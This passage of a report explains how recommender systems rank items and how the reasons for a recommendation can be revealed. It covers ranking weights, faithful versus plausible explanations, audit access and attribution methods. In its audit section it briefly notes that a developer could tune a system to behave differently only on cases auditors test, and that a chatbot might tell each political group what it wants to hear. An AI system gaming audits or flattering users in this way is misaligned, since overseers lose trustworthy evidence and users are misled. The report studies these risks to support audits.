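# Transparency of recommender systems: how the reasons behind algorithmic recommendations can be revealed

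## How does a recommender system choose, and where could its reasons lie?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be social media posts, videos, products, songs, news stories or job advertisements. Unlike a search engine, the system needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts this among the main benefits of recommender systems, since readers cannot search for events they have not yet heard of. It also gives the company that runs the system wide discretion over what appears, because no search term limits the selection. Transparency here is the degree to which people can find out why the system chose one item over others.

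Recommender systems are older than the web. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), in *Into the Driver's Seat With Social Media Content Feeds*, trace them to Grundy, a 1979 program that matched books to rough profiles of readers. Amazon put the first widely known large-scale system online in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. According to Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, social media companies made recommendation algorithms central only in the 2010s. By then people had far more to read than they had time for. Instagram has said that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before it began ranking them.

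### The path of one request

When a user opens her feed, the app requests it from the company's servers. The servers first retrieve candidates, the items that might be shown. Services at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, choose from tens to hundreds of millions of items, and its engineers report in *TGR* (2026) that each stage has only tens of milliseconds. A fast, rough procedure therefore cuts the library down, typically to a few hundred candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows, some from items those accounts reacted to, and some from sources with no visible tie to her. An item that retrieval misses cannot appear, even if later stages would have ranked it highly.

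Next, a ranking model, the learned part of the system, predicts the chance that the user will like, reply to or share each candidate, or the number of seconds she will watch it. The company may care more about revenue, or about whether she comes back next month, but it has no good way to connect those outcomes to the choice of a single post. Engineers use likes and viewing times as stand-ins because they give feedback on every item. The predictions are rough. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the items they receive, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Even a complete explanation of why a post came first will therefore often rest on a probability of a few percent.

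Most of these predictions start from collaborative filtering, which infers what one person will like from the behaviour of other people. In its simplest form, it produces recommendations such as "customers who bought this also bought that". The system treats two products as similar if the same people bought both, and two people as similar if they bought the same products, without needing any information about the products themselves. The method works because behavioural records are plentiful. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record on more than half a million of them. Data about the content, or about the user's age and location, matters mainly when a post or an account is new and has no such record.

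An embedding turns the same records into positions in space. The idea grew out of a contest that Netflix launched in 2006, with a million-dollar prize and a public file of 100 million film ratings. The ratings can be laid out in a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, with nearly all the cells empty. The contestants' algorithms fitted a short list of numbers to each user and each film, so that combining a user's list with a film's list came close to reproducing the known rating. Combining the lists in the same way then predicted the missing ratings. In a simplified example, one number might measure how funny a video is and another how informative it is. Current systems commonly use a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, usually learned by a neural network, and treat them as coordinates. A user and a post that lie close together are a likely match.

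Nobody names these coordinates, which makes it harder to identify the reason for a recommendation. Some Netflix users complained that the company seemed to pick thumbnails by race, showing Black viewers minor Black characters from a film. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because viewing history can contain enough information for an algorithm to reconstruct race, or something like it, without a field for it.

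With several predictions for each candidate, the system needs a single number by which to sort. A common method is a weighted sum. Each predicted response has a ranking weight, which engineers set by hand or tune with software, and the score is the weight of a like times the probability of a like, plus the weight of a reply times the probability of a reply, and so on through the list. Take two posts and two possible sets of weights:

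| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 5 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

B wins with the first set of weights, and A wins with the second. The user, her history and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, so the change in weights causes the different result. The order reverses at a reply weight of 2, where both posts score 0.14. A different prediction could also have reversed it. With a reply weight of 5, A would have won by 0.30 to 0.29 if the model had put A's chance of a reply at 0.04.

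The system changes the sorted list before the user sees it as a feed. Filters remove duplicates and items that break safety rules. Other rules spread the feed over several authors and topics, since a user who likes one author would otherwise see little else. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, places the goals of diversity, fairness and revenue at this last stage. Advertisements and items that staff want people to see also go in here. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents that describe "heating", in which employees push a video into feeds until it reaches a chosen number of views.

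Some large companies have begun to replace this sequence. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, described in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) a single model that by then handled about a quarter of requests in the main sections of its apps. Each video has a three-part code, ordered from coarse to fine, and the model generates the codes of videos to show, much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou's engineers wanted to replace a system that introduced hundreds of competing goals at different stages. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) treats such generative models as the emerging foundation of the industry, though companies are replacing older systems piecemeal. One of Tencent's new models still gives each candidate separate scores for several possible user responses, and the old safety, duplicate and business-rule filters remain in place.

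A generative model may have no table of ranking weights to look up. Developers first train it to continue a user's history, then adjust it with rewards. According to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which reviews systems of this kind, the rewards may come from a learned model of preferences, from users' own feedback or from a formula written for the task. A preference for replies over likes would then be somewhere in the model's parameters, and the reward that produced it would be its clearest record.

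### Six places to look for a reason

In this report, a factor is a consideration if changing it could change which item the system chooses. The worked example has at least two kinds of consideration, the predictions and the weights. A real system has many more, in different places. Suppose post B reached the top of the feed and the user asks, "Why was I shown this?"

| Where the reason lies | A true answer | A change that could have kept B off the top |
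|---|---|---|
| The user's data | You replied to this author four times last week. | Deleting those replies from the history |
| The learned model | It put your chance of replying at 0.05, since people with similar records reply to posts like this one. | Training the model on other people's behaviour |
| The ranking weights | A reply counts five times as much as a like. | A reply weight below 2 |
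| Hand-written rules | A limit on posts from one author moved a higher-scoring post down. | Lifting the limit |
| The training objective | Engineers trained the model to predict replies, and never asked whether readers were glad to have seen the post. | Training on survey answers |
| The company's purpose | The company earns more when users interact more. | A different source of revenue |

All six answers can be true of the same post at once, but one is of little use in place of another. Someone who wants fewer posts like B can act on the first answer but not the third, while a legislator can act on the third but not the first. For a "heated" video, the first row may be nearly empty because an employee's decision was the main reason the video was recommended.

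The later rows explain a single item only indirectly. An objective shapes every prediction a model makes. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks because completed views were orders of magnitude more plentiful. That choice is part of the reason for every video the model went on to recommend, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. A company's purpose is an even less direct explanation. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, who worked from patents, published code, company documents and leaks, conclude that differences between feeds follow mainly from how companies make money. YouTube mainly carries brand advertising, which suits long, quiet viewing, while Facebook sells ads designed to get clicks, which suits interaction. This fits what happened when each company changed its objective. Total views and engagement fell when YouTube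 turned to watch time in 2012, and time on the platform fell when Facebook turned to interaction in 2018. This is good evidence about the direction of a whole feed, but nobody could use it to predict whether item A or item B comes first.

A system's stated purpose can also conflict with its weights. When Facebook changed its formula in 2018, it said that it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan pieced the formula together from company statements and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, then an employee. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. The formula also adjusted each score for the user's closeness to the poster, apparently to favour friends more than the predictions alone would have. By 2019 the company had learned that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that divisive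 posts were gaining reach. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high, which may well have rewarded posts that started arguments. A user who asked in 2018 why an angry post had come first could truthfully have been told that the company wanted to bring her closer to her friends, but a truthful explanation based on the weights would have been quite different.

The two accounts of social media feeds differ on how much control designers have. Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over how their algorithms affect public life, because the effects emerge from millions of users and creators reacting to the system and to each other. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy object to describing feeds as something companies can steer but not fully control, since this lets companies take credit for what people like and avoid blame for the rest. The disagreement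 is narrower than it looks, because an algorithm can have a definite reason for putting B above A even if its effects on society are unforeseen. Narayanan himself holds that the algorithms are simple to understand, although companies withhold the details.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation names the considerations that produced the recommendation. A plausible explanation convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose post B, a bread recipe, carries the caption "because you follow cooking accounts". The user does follow cooking accounts, so the caption convinces her. But if the system would have chosen B without those follows, purely because she keeps replying to its author, the caption is unfaithful, since the follows played no part in the choice. An explanation can also be partly faithful, naming some considerations and leaving out others, and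 researchers call the measured degree of faithfulness fidelity.

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the recommendation. Stray and colleagues describe one common version, in which developers train a second model to produce explanations from the first model's inputs and outputs. They contrast this with recommenders that are explainable by design. For example, a recommender that works by combining sets can report that a film appeared because the user dislikes science fiction except when it is about space exploration, and that explanation describes the computation itself. A post-hoc explanation may also be accurate, but someone has to check it against the recommender, because the way it is produced doesn't guarantee a match.

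Experiments show that users can like or benefit from an explanation that doesn't represent how the algorithm worked. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim, 2024) reviews two older studies. In 2000 Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining recommendations based on the ratings of similar users. People liked simple displays best, such as a statement of how those users had rated the item, and gave markedly lower marks to displays that represented how the algorithm worked, such as a full graph of the similar users. In 2009 Vig and colleagues used descriptive tags to explain film recommendations that the algorithm had computed from ratings, and the explanations still helped users.

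A later experiment, *Why should I not follow you?* (2020), gave people smartphone recommendations in a mock online shop, along with reasons for and against each phone. The method made no assumptions about how the recommender worked. Most scores for trust, engagement and effectiveness were around 4 and 5, while scores for transparency peaked around 3, which the paper attributed to the reasons being unable to show how the system had picked the phones. People found the reasons useful for choosing a phone but were less sure that they had learned anything about the recommender, and that judgment seems about right. This was one study in an artificial shop, so users may not always notice the difference elsewhere.

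### What explanations are for

Whether a plausible explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. Tintarev and Masthoff's list of seven aims has become the standard one, and Stray and colleagues give short definitions. Transparency means showing how the system works. Scrutability means letting users tell the system that it is wrong. Trust is confidence in the system, and satisfaction is the user's sense of having benefited. Effectiveness means helping people pursue their own aims, in practice by choosing items they will turn out to like. Persuasiveness means changing what people believe or do, for instance by getting them to try the item. Efficiency, in the more usual sense used in *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?* (2023), means helping people decide faster.

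Among the aims of explanation, only transparency requires a faithful account of the choice, though scrutability is of little use without one, because correcting a factor that played no part in the choice changes nothing. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, states that persuasiveness does not depend on whether an explanation honestly reflects the model, and that it mainly serves sellers and content creators.

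Making an explanation more persuasive can make it less effective. *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) measured both qualities by having participants rate an item after reading only an explanation, then again after reading a full description, and subtracting the second rating from the first. A difference near zero means that the explanation was effective, because it led participants to the judgement they would have reached with all the facts. A positive difference means that it oversold the item. Explanations that the study classed as motivating averaged 0.2 above the full description, and explanations drawn from the item's content averaged 0.3 below it. These gaps are small, but a company would notice their direction, because people who would have been disappointed by an item skip it when the explanation is accurate, and the company loses those clicks. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013),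 which studied recommendations that cite a user's friends, similarly concluded that stronger persuasion might raise consumption, at some risk to trust if people end up with things they do not like.

Transparency can also conflict with trust. An honest explanation may be too hard to follow, or may reveal something the user objects to, and she may be right to trust the system less as a result. According to Narayanan, Netflix and Spotify found that explanations made their recommendations more persuasive, and changed their algorithms to provide them. Companies that find this have a commercial motive to offer explanations, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

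In many studies, the score for "transparency" measures only whether users felt they understood. *Concentrating on the Impact* used ratings of this kind, which are a fair measure of satisfaction with an explanation but cannot show that the explanation was true.

### Who needs to know what

Most of the reasons that are useful to a user are in the first row of the table of answers. These are which of her actions led to a recommendation and what she could change. The change also has to work, and her satisfaction may not show whether it does. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported more satisfaction with a feed after they received controls whose effects were random.

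Creators want to know why a post reached few people, but this is hard to work out because reach normally varies so much. In one study of TikTok, an account's most popular video was on average 64 times as popular as its median video. Platforms also quietly demote some posts, and small demotions can have large effects. In Narayanan's simulation, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% hardly changed its spread, but cutting it by 20% reduced its spread tenfold. A creator who sees only the totals cannot tell a demotion from bad luck, and would need the company to disclose its demotion rule and whether it applied to the post.

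Engineers have access to nearly everything in the system but still need explanations, mainly to find faults. When a good item fails to appear, they need to know whether retrieval missed it, the model scored it too low, or a filter removed it. Kuaishou's team complained that stages with different models and goals interfere with each other.

Auditors, the outside researchers and inspectors who test a system, care less about one person's feed than about patterns across many. They want to know whether a platform favours some kinds of content and which component is responsible, but they can mostly see only the output. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson et al., 2025) says that nearly everything else about a feed is hidden from the public, and compares feeds with cars, which independent agencies can crash-test. An undated report from Harvard's Belfer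 Center calls for researchers and regulatory agencies to have more data on the practices and outcomes of recommendation algorithms.

Regulators and courts need the information in the lower rows of the table, which cover decisions that companies could have made differently. Legislators need to know how a proposed rule would change a working system. For example, a ban on using one kind of personal data may do little if the model can infer the same information from users' behaviour. In a primer for judges in the United States, STRIPED (2026), a public health programme at Harvard, argues that they must separate what users posted from how the platform designed its product, because the foreseeability of harm, the constitutional protection of speech and platforms' legal immunity for users' content all depend on that distinction. A caption such as "because you follow cooking accounts" does not help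 judges make this distinction, even when it is faithful.

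## Why might judging the outputs alone be a mistake?

Anyone with an account can see what a recommender system shows them, but the considerations behind each choice are mostly hidden. If only the outputs mattered, nobody outside the company would need to see those considerations. Google came close to saying this in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes the claim and calls it unsubstantiated.

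A recommender's outputs are the items it shows, their order, and whatever one can count from them, such as the share of posts on a topic. The argument against judging these alone runs as follows:

1. Different considerations can produce the same outputs.
2. Some wrongs lie in the process of choosing, whatever items appear at the end of it.
3. The usual defence of recommenders is that they give people what they prefer, and whether they do depends on what their data measure.
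4. Repairing a recommender, or predicting what it will do in new conditions, takes knowledge of what produced its outputs.

Therefore someone who looks only at outputs will miss part of what she ought to judge.

The claims about process, preference and repair each give a separate reason to care which considerations produced an output. Such reasons are needed because a difference in method doesn't always matter. Nobody minds, for example, if two calculators multiply by different methods and get the same result. Because the three reasons are separate, the argument could still hold if one of them failed.

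### The same list for different reasons

One hypothetical recommender ranks items by interest, meaning how much the user would say she cares about them. Another ranks them by compulsive pull, meaning how likely she is to keep watching whether or not she is glad to. The scores below are invented.

| Item | Interest | Compulsive pull | Place by interest | Place by pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery lesson | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
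| Football highlights | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bank advert | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Street argument | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |

Without the street argument, both recommenders list cookery first, football second and the advert third. A tester could not tell which one she was using, however often she reloaded the page. When the street argument becomes available, it comes third under one rule and first under the other.

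The three original items are even less informative than this suggests, because each scores exactly 0.1 lower on pull than on interest. Suppose a recommender scores each item as (1 − *w*) × interest + *w* × pull, where *w* is the weight given to pull. Every value of *w* from 0 to 1 puts the three items in the same order. The street argument scores 0.3 + 0.65*w*, against 0.6 − 0.1*w* for the football and 0.9 − 0.1*w* for the cookery lesson. It comes third if *w* is below 0.4, second if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and first if *w* is above 0.8. One well-chosen item narrows *w* to a range, but it doesn't identify the rule. A recommender that favoured videos with shouting in them, without measuring pull, could also put the argument first.

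A tester also has little reason to try such an item unless she already suspects that pull matters. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that an AI system accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so testers choose some, and their choices can bias their conclusions. A finite number of tests can prove that a fault exists, but proving that there are none requires further assumptions about the system.

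The example proves less than it may seem to, however, because the two recommenders do differ in their outputs. The tester misses the difference because the sample is too narrow. If two systems ranked every possible item alike for every possible user, and kept doing so after any change to either, it would be hard to say how their considerations differed.

### Wrongs in the process

Some complaints about a recommender would remain even if every item it showed were harmless. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* points out that platforms may use people's data for purposes other than making recommendations, and that users arguably have a right to know about those purposes. Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, argue that people, as democratic citizens as well as consumers, can demand that very large platforms respect their interests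 in the optimization process. A user cannot tell from her feed whether a platform uses her data for other purposes or whether its optimization process respects her interests.

Manipulation is a harder case, because philosophers disagree about what it is. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters sound arguments, but only because she thinks sound arguments will win her the election. A rival who cares whether the speech is true could give the same one word for word. If she is manipulating the voters and her rival is not, nobody could tell from the transcripts.

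Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The person is not conscious of what is affecting her decision and could not easily find out. On this view, secrecy distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Manipulation may cost people money, but the three authors think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions.

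Under this account, whether a recommender trained to predict engagement manipulates people can vary from user to user. If two users see the same posts, one who believes that her feed simply shows her friends' latest posts may be a victim of manipulation, while one who knows that predicted replies decide the order may not be. A notice that users understood could therefore end the manipulation without changing what they see. This remedy is limited, however, because a company can disclose how its recommender works without making the model any simpler. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi et al. trace the opacity of recommendations to the complexity of the models as well as to secrecy.

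Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that secrecy is the wrong test for manipulation. His paper *(Online) Manipulation* describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who uses Twitter. She believes that its algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still ends up resenting the media and the Left. She has not been deceived about the radicals' intentions, yet they still seem to be manipulating her. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether a wrong took place would then depend on how alert the victim was, and governments would be tempted to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

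On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates a person by steering her towards a behaviour without caring whether the method shows her any reasons she may have for it. He first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) changed the word to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan carefully. He also clarified that no designer has to intend the result. A system's influence can have a function, such as keeping people watching, that explains why it offers one item and not another. The influence is manipulative if the aim of showing users their reasons plays no part in that explanation. His example is YouTube's "watch next" list, which may include an extremist video even though nothing in the process checks whether the user has a reason to watch it.

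To test for manipulation, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. By his definition, "yes" indicates manipulation. He treats "no" as the sign of manipulation when he discusses reminders from a meditation app, but this must be a slip. For a recommender trained on engagement, the answer is "yes" for nearly every item. It would rank a bread recipe first because it predicted a reply, even if the user had no reason to read about bread. The test therefore classifies nearly the whole feed as manipulative, including the parts that users welcome.

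Klenk accepts that his definition of manipulation is broad enough to include much ordinary selling and the way parents handle small children, and he denies that manipulation is always wrong. That makes his account easier to believe but less useful for criticizing recommenders. Someone who shows that a feed is manipulative in his sense still has to show that the manipulation is wrong, perhaps because the company profits from it or because users never agreed to it.

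Both accounts imply that the evidence lies outside the recommended items, but finding it doesn't require examining the inside of a learned model. To find hidden influence, an investigator has to learn what users understand about their feeds, which she could do with a survey. To find indifferent influence, she has to learn what the engineers trained the system to do and why the company chose that goal.

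Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. A company that showed true explanations only because they raised clicks would resemble Gorin's politician, who used good arguments for a similar reason.

### What preference data measure

The usual defence of recommenders is that they estimate what people prefer and then supply it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this the dominant story in research on recommenders, and point out that it is a moral justification as well as a technical description. It assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that recommenders provide this benefit. The two philosophers judge the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that most research in the field has no coherent view of how choice,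 preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

The defence infers a preference from a choice, then a benefit from satisfying that preference, and both inferences can fail. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) explains how, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are plain wants, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own wants. A person may watch videos of street arguments every night while wishing she didn't want to. Her viewing history contains strong evidence of the first-order desire but almost none of the second-order one, so a recommender that relies on it will keep frustrating the desire she endorses on reflection.

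Designers seem to know that engagement is an imperfect sign of value. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022). It multiplies the probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, and adds 4 times the expected viewing time. It subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the post is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait, so a 10% chance of clickbait cancels out a 10% chance of a share. The clickbait penalty would be unnecessary if every click revealed a preference and people always benefited from getting what they preferred, so it reflects somebody's judgment that some clicks should not count.

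Adding up the behaviour of many users doesn't avoid such judgments. Stray and colleagues compare this to voting, where somebody still has to decide what people vote on.

A recommender may also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), training for long-run results rewards a system for manipulating what users like, and systems that optimize only for the immediate response can cause undesirable shifts too. Suppose that months of street arguments raised the user's interest in them from 0.3 to 0.95. Because one recommender had changed her interests, both recommenders in the example would now put the argument first, and their outputs would no longer show how they differ.

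Defenders of recommenders can point out that nearly everyone would surely rather have Netflix's suggestions than a random selection of films. This preference shows that viewing data contain some information about what people like. But random selection is a low standard, and beating it doesn't show that the top suggestion is the one that would do the viewer most good.

Recommenders can also be judged by other standards. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that when it is unclear whether a suggestion would benefit the user, a recommender should make none, or make one that is less likely to leave her worse off. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, draws instead on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, the things a person is able to do and to be, only some of which show up in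 observed behaviour.

This is a strong argument against measuring success by engagement, but a weaker one against judging outputs. Someone could accept everything Khosrowi and Beck say and conclude that researchers should measure outcomes better, by asking users a month later whether they were glad they saw what they did. She would want to know what the company trained its system to predict, so that she could assess its claims of success, but she would not need to know why any particular item came first.

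Brown suggests that users themselves might need to know why a system recommends something. Recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, but an opaque system may lead them to false conclusions. For example, a man who keeps receiving videos about changing careers may start to wonder whether he is unhappy at work. That thought is worth pursuing if the system chose the videos because of what he reads late at night, but the videos are no evidence about him if employees pushed them to everyone that week.

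### Repair and prediction

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access an auditor may have. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets her examine the whole model, including its parameters and internal activity, and retrain it to see what changes. Grey-box access gives her part of this. What they call outside-the-box access gives her information about how developers built and use the system, such as code, training data, internal documents and test results. They write about AI systems in general, and much of their evidence comes from language and image models, but several of their points apply to recommenders.

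One reason is that black-box tests do not let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. An outsider who notices that a post is missing from a feed cannot tell which stage dropped it, and each stage would need a different repair.

A company that doesn't know the cause of a bad recommendation may treat only the symptom. Suppose users complain about the street argument and the company blocks it. If the recommender ranks by pull, another video with a pull of 0.9 and an interest of 0.1 can take its place the next day. Casper and colleagues say that someone with only black-box results can mainly respond by training the system on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place and create new ones. They also warn that a developer who knows which cases auditors will test can change the system's behaviour on those cases alone.

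For prediction, they give the example of a chatbot that may tell conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. An auditor could compare a thousand of its answers, find no such difference, and still be unsure about the next one. She would have stronger evidence that the chatbot would not adjust its answers to users' politics if a classifier (a program that sorts cases into groups), trained on the activity inside the model, could not tell which users had revealed that they were conservative. The same test could help with the dispute over race and Netflix thumbnails, but if the classifier could identify users' race, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may contain information about race without using it.

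In early 2024 Casper and colleagues conceded that methods for examining the inside of models were imperfect, and that analysing a large model thoroughly was still an unsolved problem. For recommenders, their case for examining documents and code is stronger than their case for examining the model. Leaked papers and company statements revealed how Facebook's 2018 formula weighted different responses, without anyone having to interpret a neural network.

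### The case for judging outputs

Recommenders affect people through what they show. A teenager who watches forty videos about crash diets in an evening sees the same content regardless of why the recommender chose it, and she keeps watching while a regulator waits to learn the reason. When only the cookery lesson, the football and the advert are available, the interest-based and pull-based recommenders affect their users in exactly the same way.

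Good reasons can also produce bad feeds. Facebook's stated aim in 2018 was to show people more from their friends and family, but divisive posts gained reach. A recommender that ranked purely by sincere interest would show posts claiming that vaccines contain microchips to a man sincerely interested in that theory. Investigators who checked only the recommender's reasons might approve of it.

Another doubt is whether learned models have reasons at all. An engineer who sets a reply weight can explain why she did so, but a neural network turns a long record of behaviour into a probability through an enormous number of small calculations. "It recommended this because you like baking" may be a simple story that people made up to explain them. Considerations in the sense used here don't require intentions or beliefs, so any system that responds to its input has some. But the doubt is still partly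 justified, because if a choice depends a little on each of ten thousand factors, a complete list of them would be faithful but useless.

Some philosophers argue that reliability matters more than explanation. Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. He concluded that patients should care more about whether careful testing has shown a diagnostic program to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argued that people mostly want explanations of algorithms for some further purpose, such as preventing discrimination, and can often pursue it by other means.

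Output tests have practical advantages as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the results of a black-box audit necessarily reflect how the system would behave in practice. The tests also do not depend on a system's internal workings, so auditors of a feed could keep using them after a company replaced a ranking formula with a generative model. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and examines when more is necessary, which puts it closer to Casper and colleagues than the two titles suggest.

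This argument shows that outputs should not be ignored. A regulator who sees a feed full of crash diets has reason enough to act, even if she must learn more before choosing the right fix. The comparison with medicine is weaker. Doctors broadly agree on what aspirin is for, and the drug stays the same from year to year. But Khosrowi and Beck dispute what a recommender is for, and companies keep retraining their models on the behaviour of people whom those models have already influenced. A recommender that reliably produces engagement may not reliably do anything its users would ask of it. Researchers running drug trials also do more than observe, since they randomly choose who receives the drug and then compare the two groups.

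### Judging behaviour under interventions

One position between the two sides, modelled on drug trials, is to judge a recommender by its behaviour under interventions, which are deliberate changes to one thing while everything else stays the same. Adding the street argument to the available items was an intervention, and it distinguished two systems that we could not have told apart by observation alone. This approach keeps the main strength of output tests, because every result is still something the system did. It also suits the search for considerations, since we can find out which factors could change a choice by changing them and seeing what happens.

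How much an auditor can learn by changing something and comparing the recommendations depends on what she can change. An outsider can create two accounts that differ in one respect, and researchers have run experiments on live feeds. Only the company can lower the weight on replies from 5 to 1, lift the limit on posts from one author, or retrain its model on survey answers. An auditor with permission to make these changes could test most of the possible reasons for a recommendation, while one who can only create accounts is largely limited to testing the effects of the user's data and the items.

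Auditors can't try every intervention, so they also need ideas about what to change. Casper and colleagues argue that code, documents and the company's own test results help auditors design better tests and find likely problems. For example, an auditor who reads in a planning document that engineers added a prediction of late-night viewing knows which test accounts to create. Looking inside the system is therefore useful even to someone who accepts only what the system does as evidence.

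A sample of ordinary feeds therefore can't show which reasons produced a recommender's outputs. Someone who could make every possible intervention could work out the reasons from the outputs, but nobody can do that. The claim about repair and prediction is still mostly right, because a repair is an intervention and the company has to know which part to change. The doubts about preference data are still a valid objection to using engagement as a measure of success, though better measures of outcomes would answer much of that objection.

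The claim that some wrongs lie in the process is the least settled, though part of it can be tested by experiment. If a company's tests showed that users were happier with one version of its feed but spent longer on another, its choice of which to launch would be good evidence of whether it cared about users' reasons. There is a proof that a provider can hide its reasons, but a company could conceal such a motive more simply by telling users it had a different one. Whether users had a right to know what their data were for does not depend on the recommender's behaviour. If a company wronged them by not telling them, an auditor could not discover this through any intervention on the system, and would have to rely on the company's records and the testimony of its staff.

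## Which parts of a user's data produced a recommendation?

The user's own data is the easiest place to look for a reason, because anyone who can run the recommender can change the data and see how the recommendations change. Attribution methods divide the credit for a recommendation among the items in the user's history, or among features of the recommended item such as its price. They usually produce a list of scores, and an app can turn the top of the list into a caption such as "because you watched *Alien*".

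### Models whose working is the explanation

Some recommenders can be explained without a separate procedure. A neighbour-based recommender scores a candidate by adding up its similarities to the items in the user's history, so each item's contribution is already part of the calculation. If a user has watched three films whose similarities to *Interstellar* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, *Interstellar* scores 1.0, and the first film contributes 60% of that score. A caption that credits only the first film is faithful to the calculation but leaves out the other 40%.

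According to *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022), researchers first tried to make predictions interpretable by constraining the models, and later turned to neighbour-based interpretations. A company can still caption a recommendation with the most similar film in the user's history after it replaces the recommender with a neural network. But the network may have relied on something else, in which case the caption is plausible but doesn't give the actual reason.

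Aspect-based models use features that people can name. A typical one stores how much each user cares about battery life or camera quality, often estimated from reviews, and how good each phone is on each. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Many designs also include unnamed numbers, like the coordinates of an embedding, because these make the predictions more accurate. If battery life adds 0.2 to a phone's score, the camera 0.1 and the unnamed numbers 0.4, then "recommended for its battery life" identifies the largest named factor, but the unnamed numbers contributed more than half the score. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, write that aspect-based methods rely heavily on structured data about features and are hard to apply where a company has only sparse records of behaviour.

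Other recommenders search a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links items to people, brands and categories. A path through the graph can be written as a sentence, such as "The user watched *Arrival*, and Denis Villeneuve directed both *Arrival* and *Dune*." When several paths connect a user to a film, the model often combines them using attention, which gives each path a learned weight. The app can then show the path with the largest weight.

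The path with the largest weight does not always have the most influence on the score. Suppose the path through the director has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, while a path through other viewers has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0.9. The first contributes 0.07 to the score and the second 0.27, almost four times as much, but the app would show the director as the reason. Some models also pass the embeddings of the user and the film directly to the final calculation. In these models, every fact in a displayed path can be true even though the path had almost no effect on the score.

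*Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) tested attention weights by removing paths and measuring how far the predicted score fell. On Amazon data about car products, the score fell further when the researchers removed the paths that their own counterfactual method rated highly than when they removed those with high attention weights. The comparison probably favoured their method, since they drew the pool of paths from its selections. The result is still some evidence that attention can rank paths in the wrong order.

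### Local surrogates and Shapley values

Most current recommenders have no steps that a person could read, so researchers compute attributions after the recommendation is made. Suppose a user has watched two films, *a* and *b*, and the model gives a third film a score of 0.6. To estimate how much each watched film contributed to that score, an engineer deletes films from a copy of her history and runs the model again.

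| Films in the history | Score of the recommended film |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| *a* only | 0.3 |
| *b* only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.6 |

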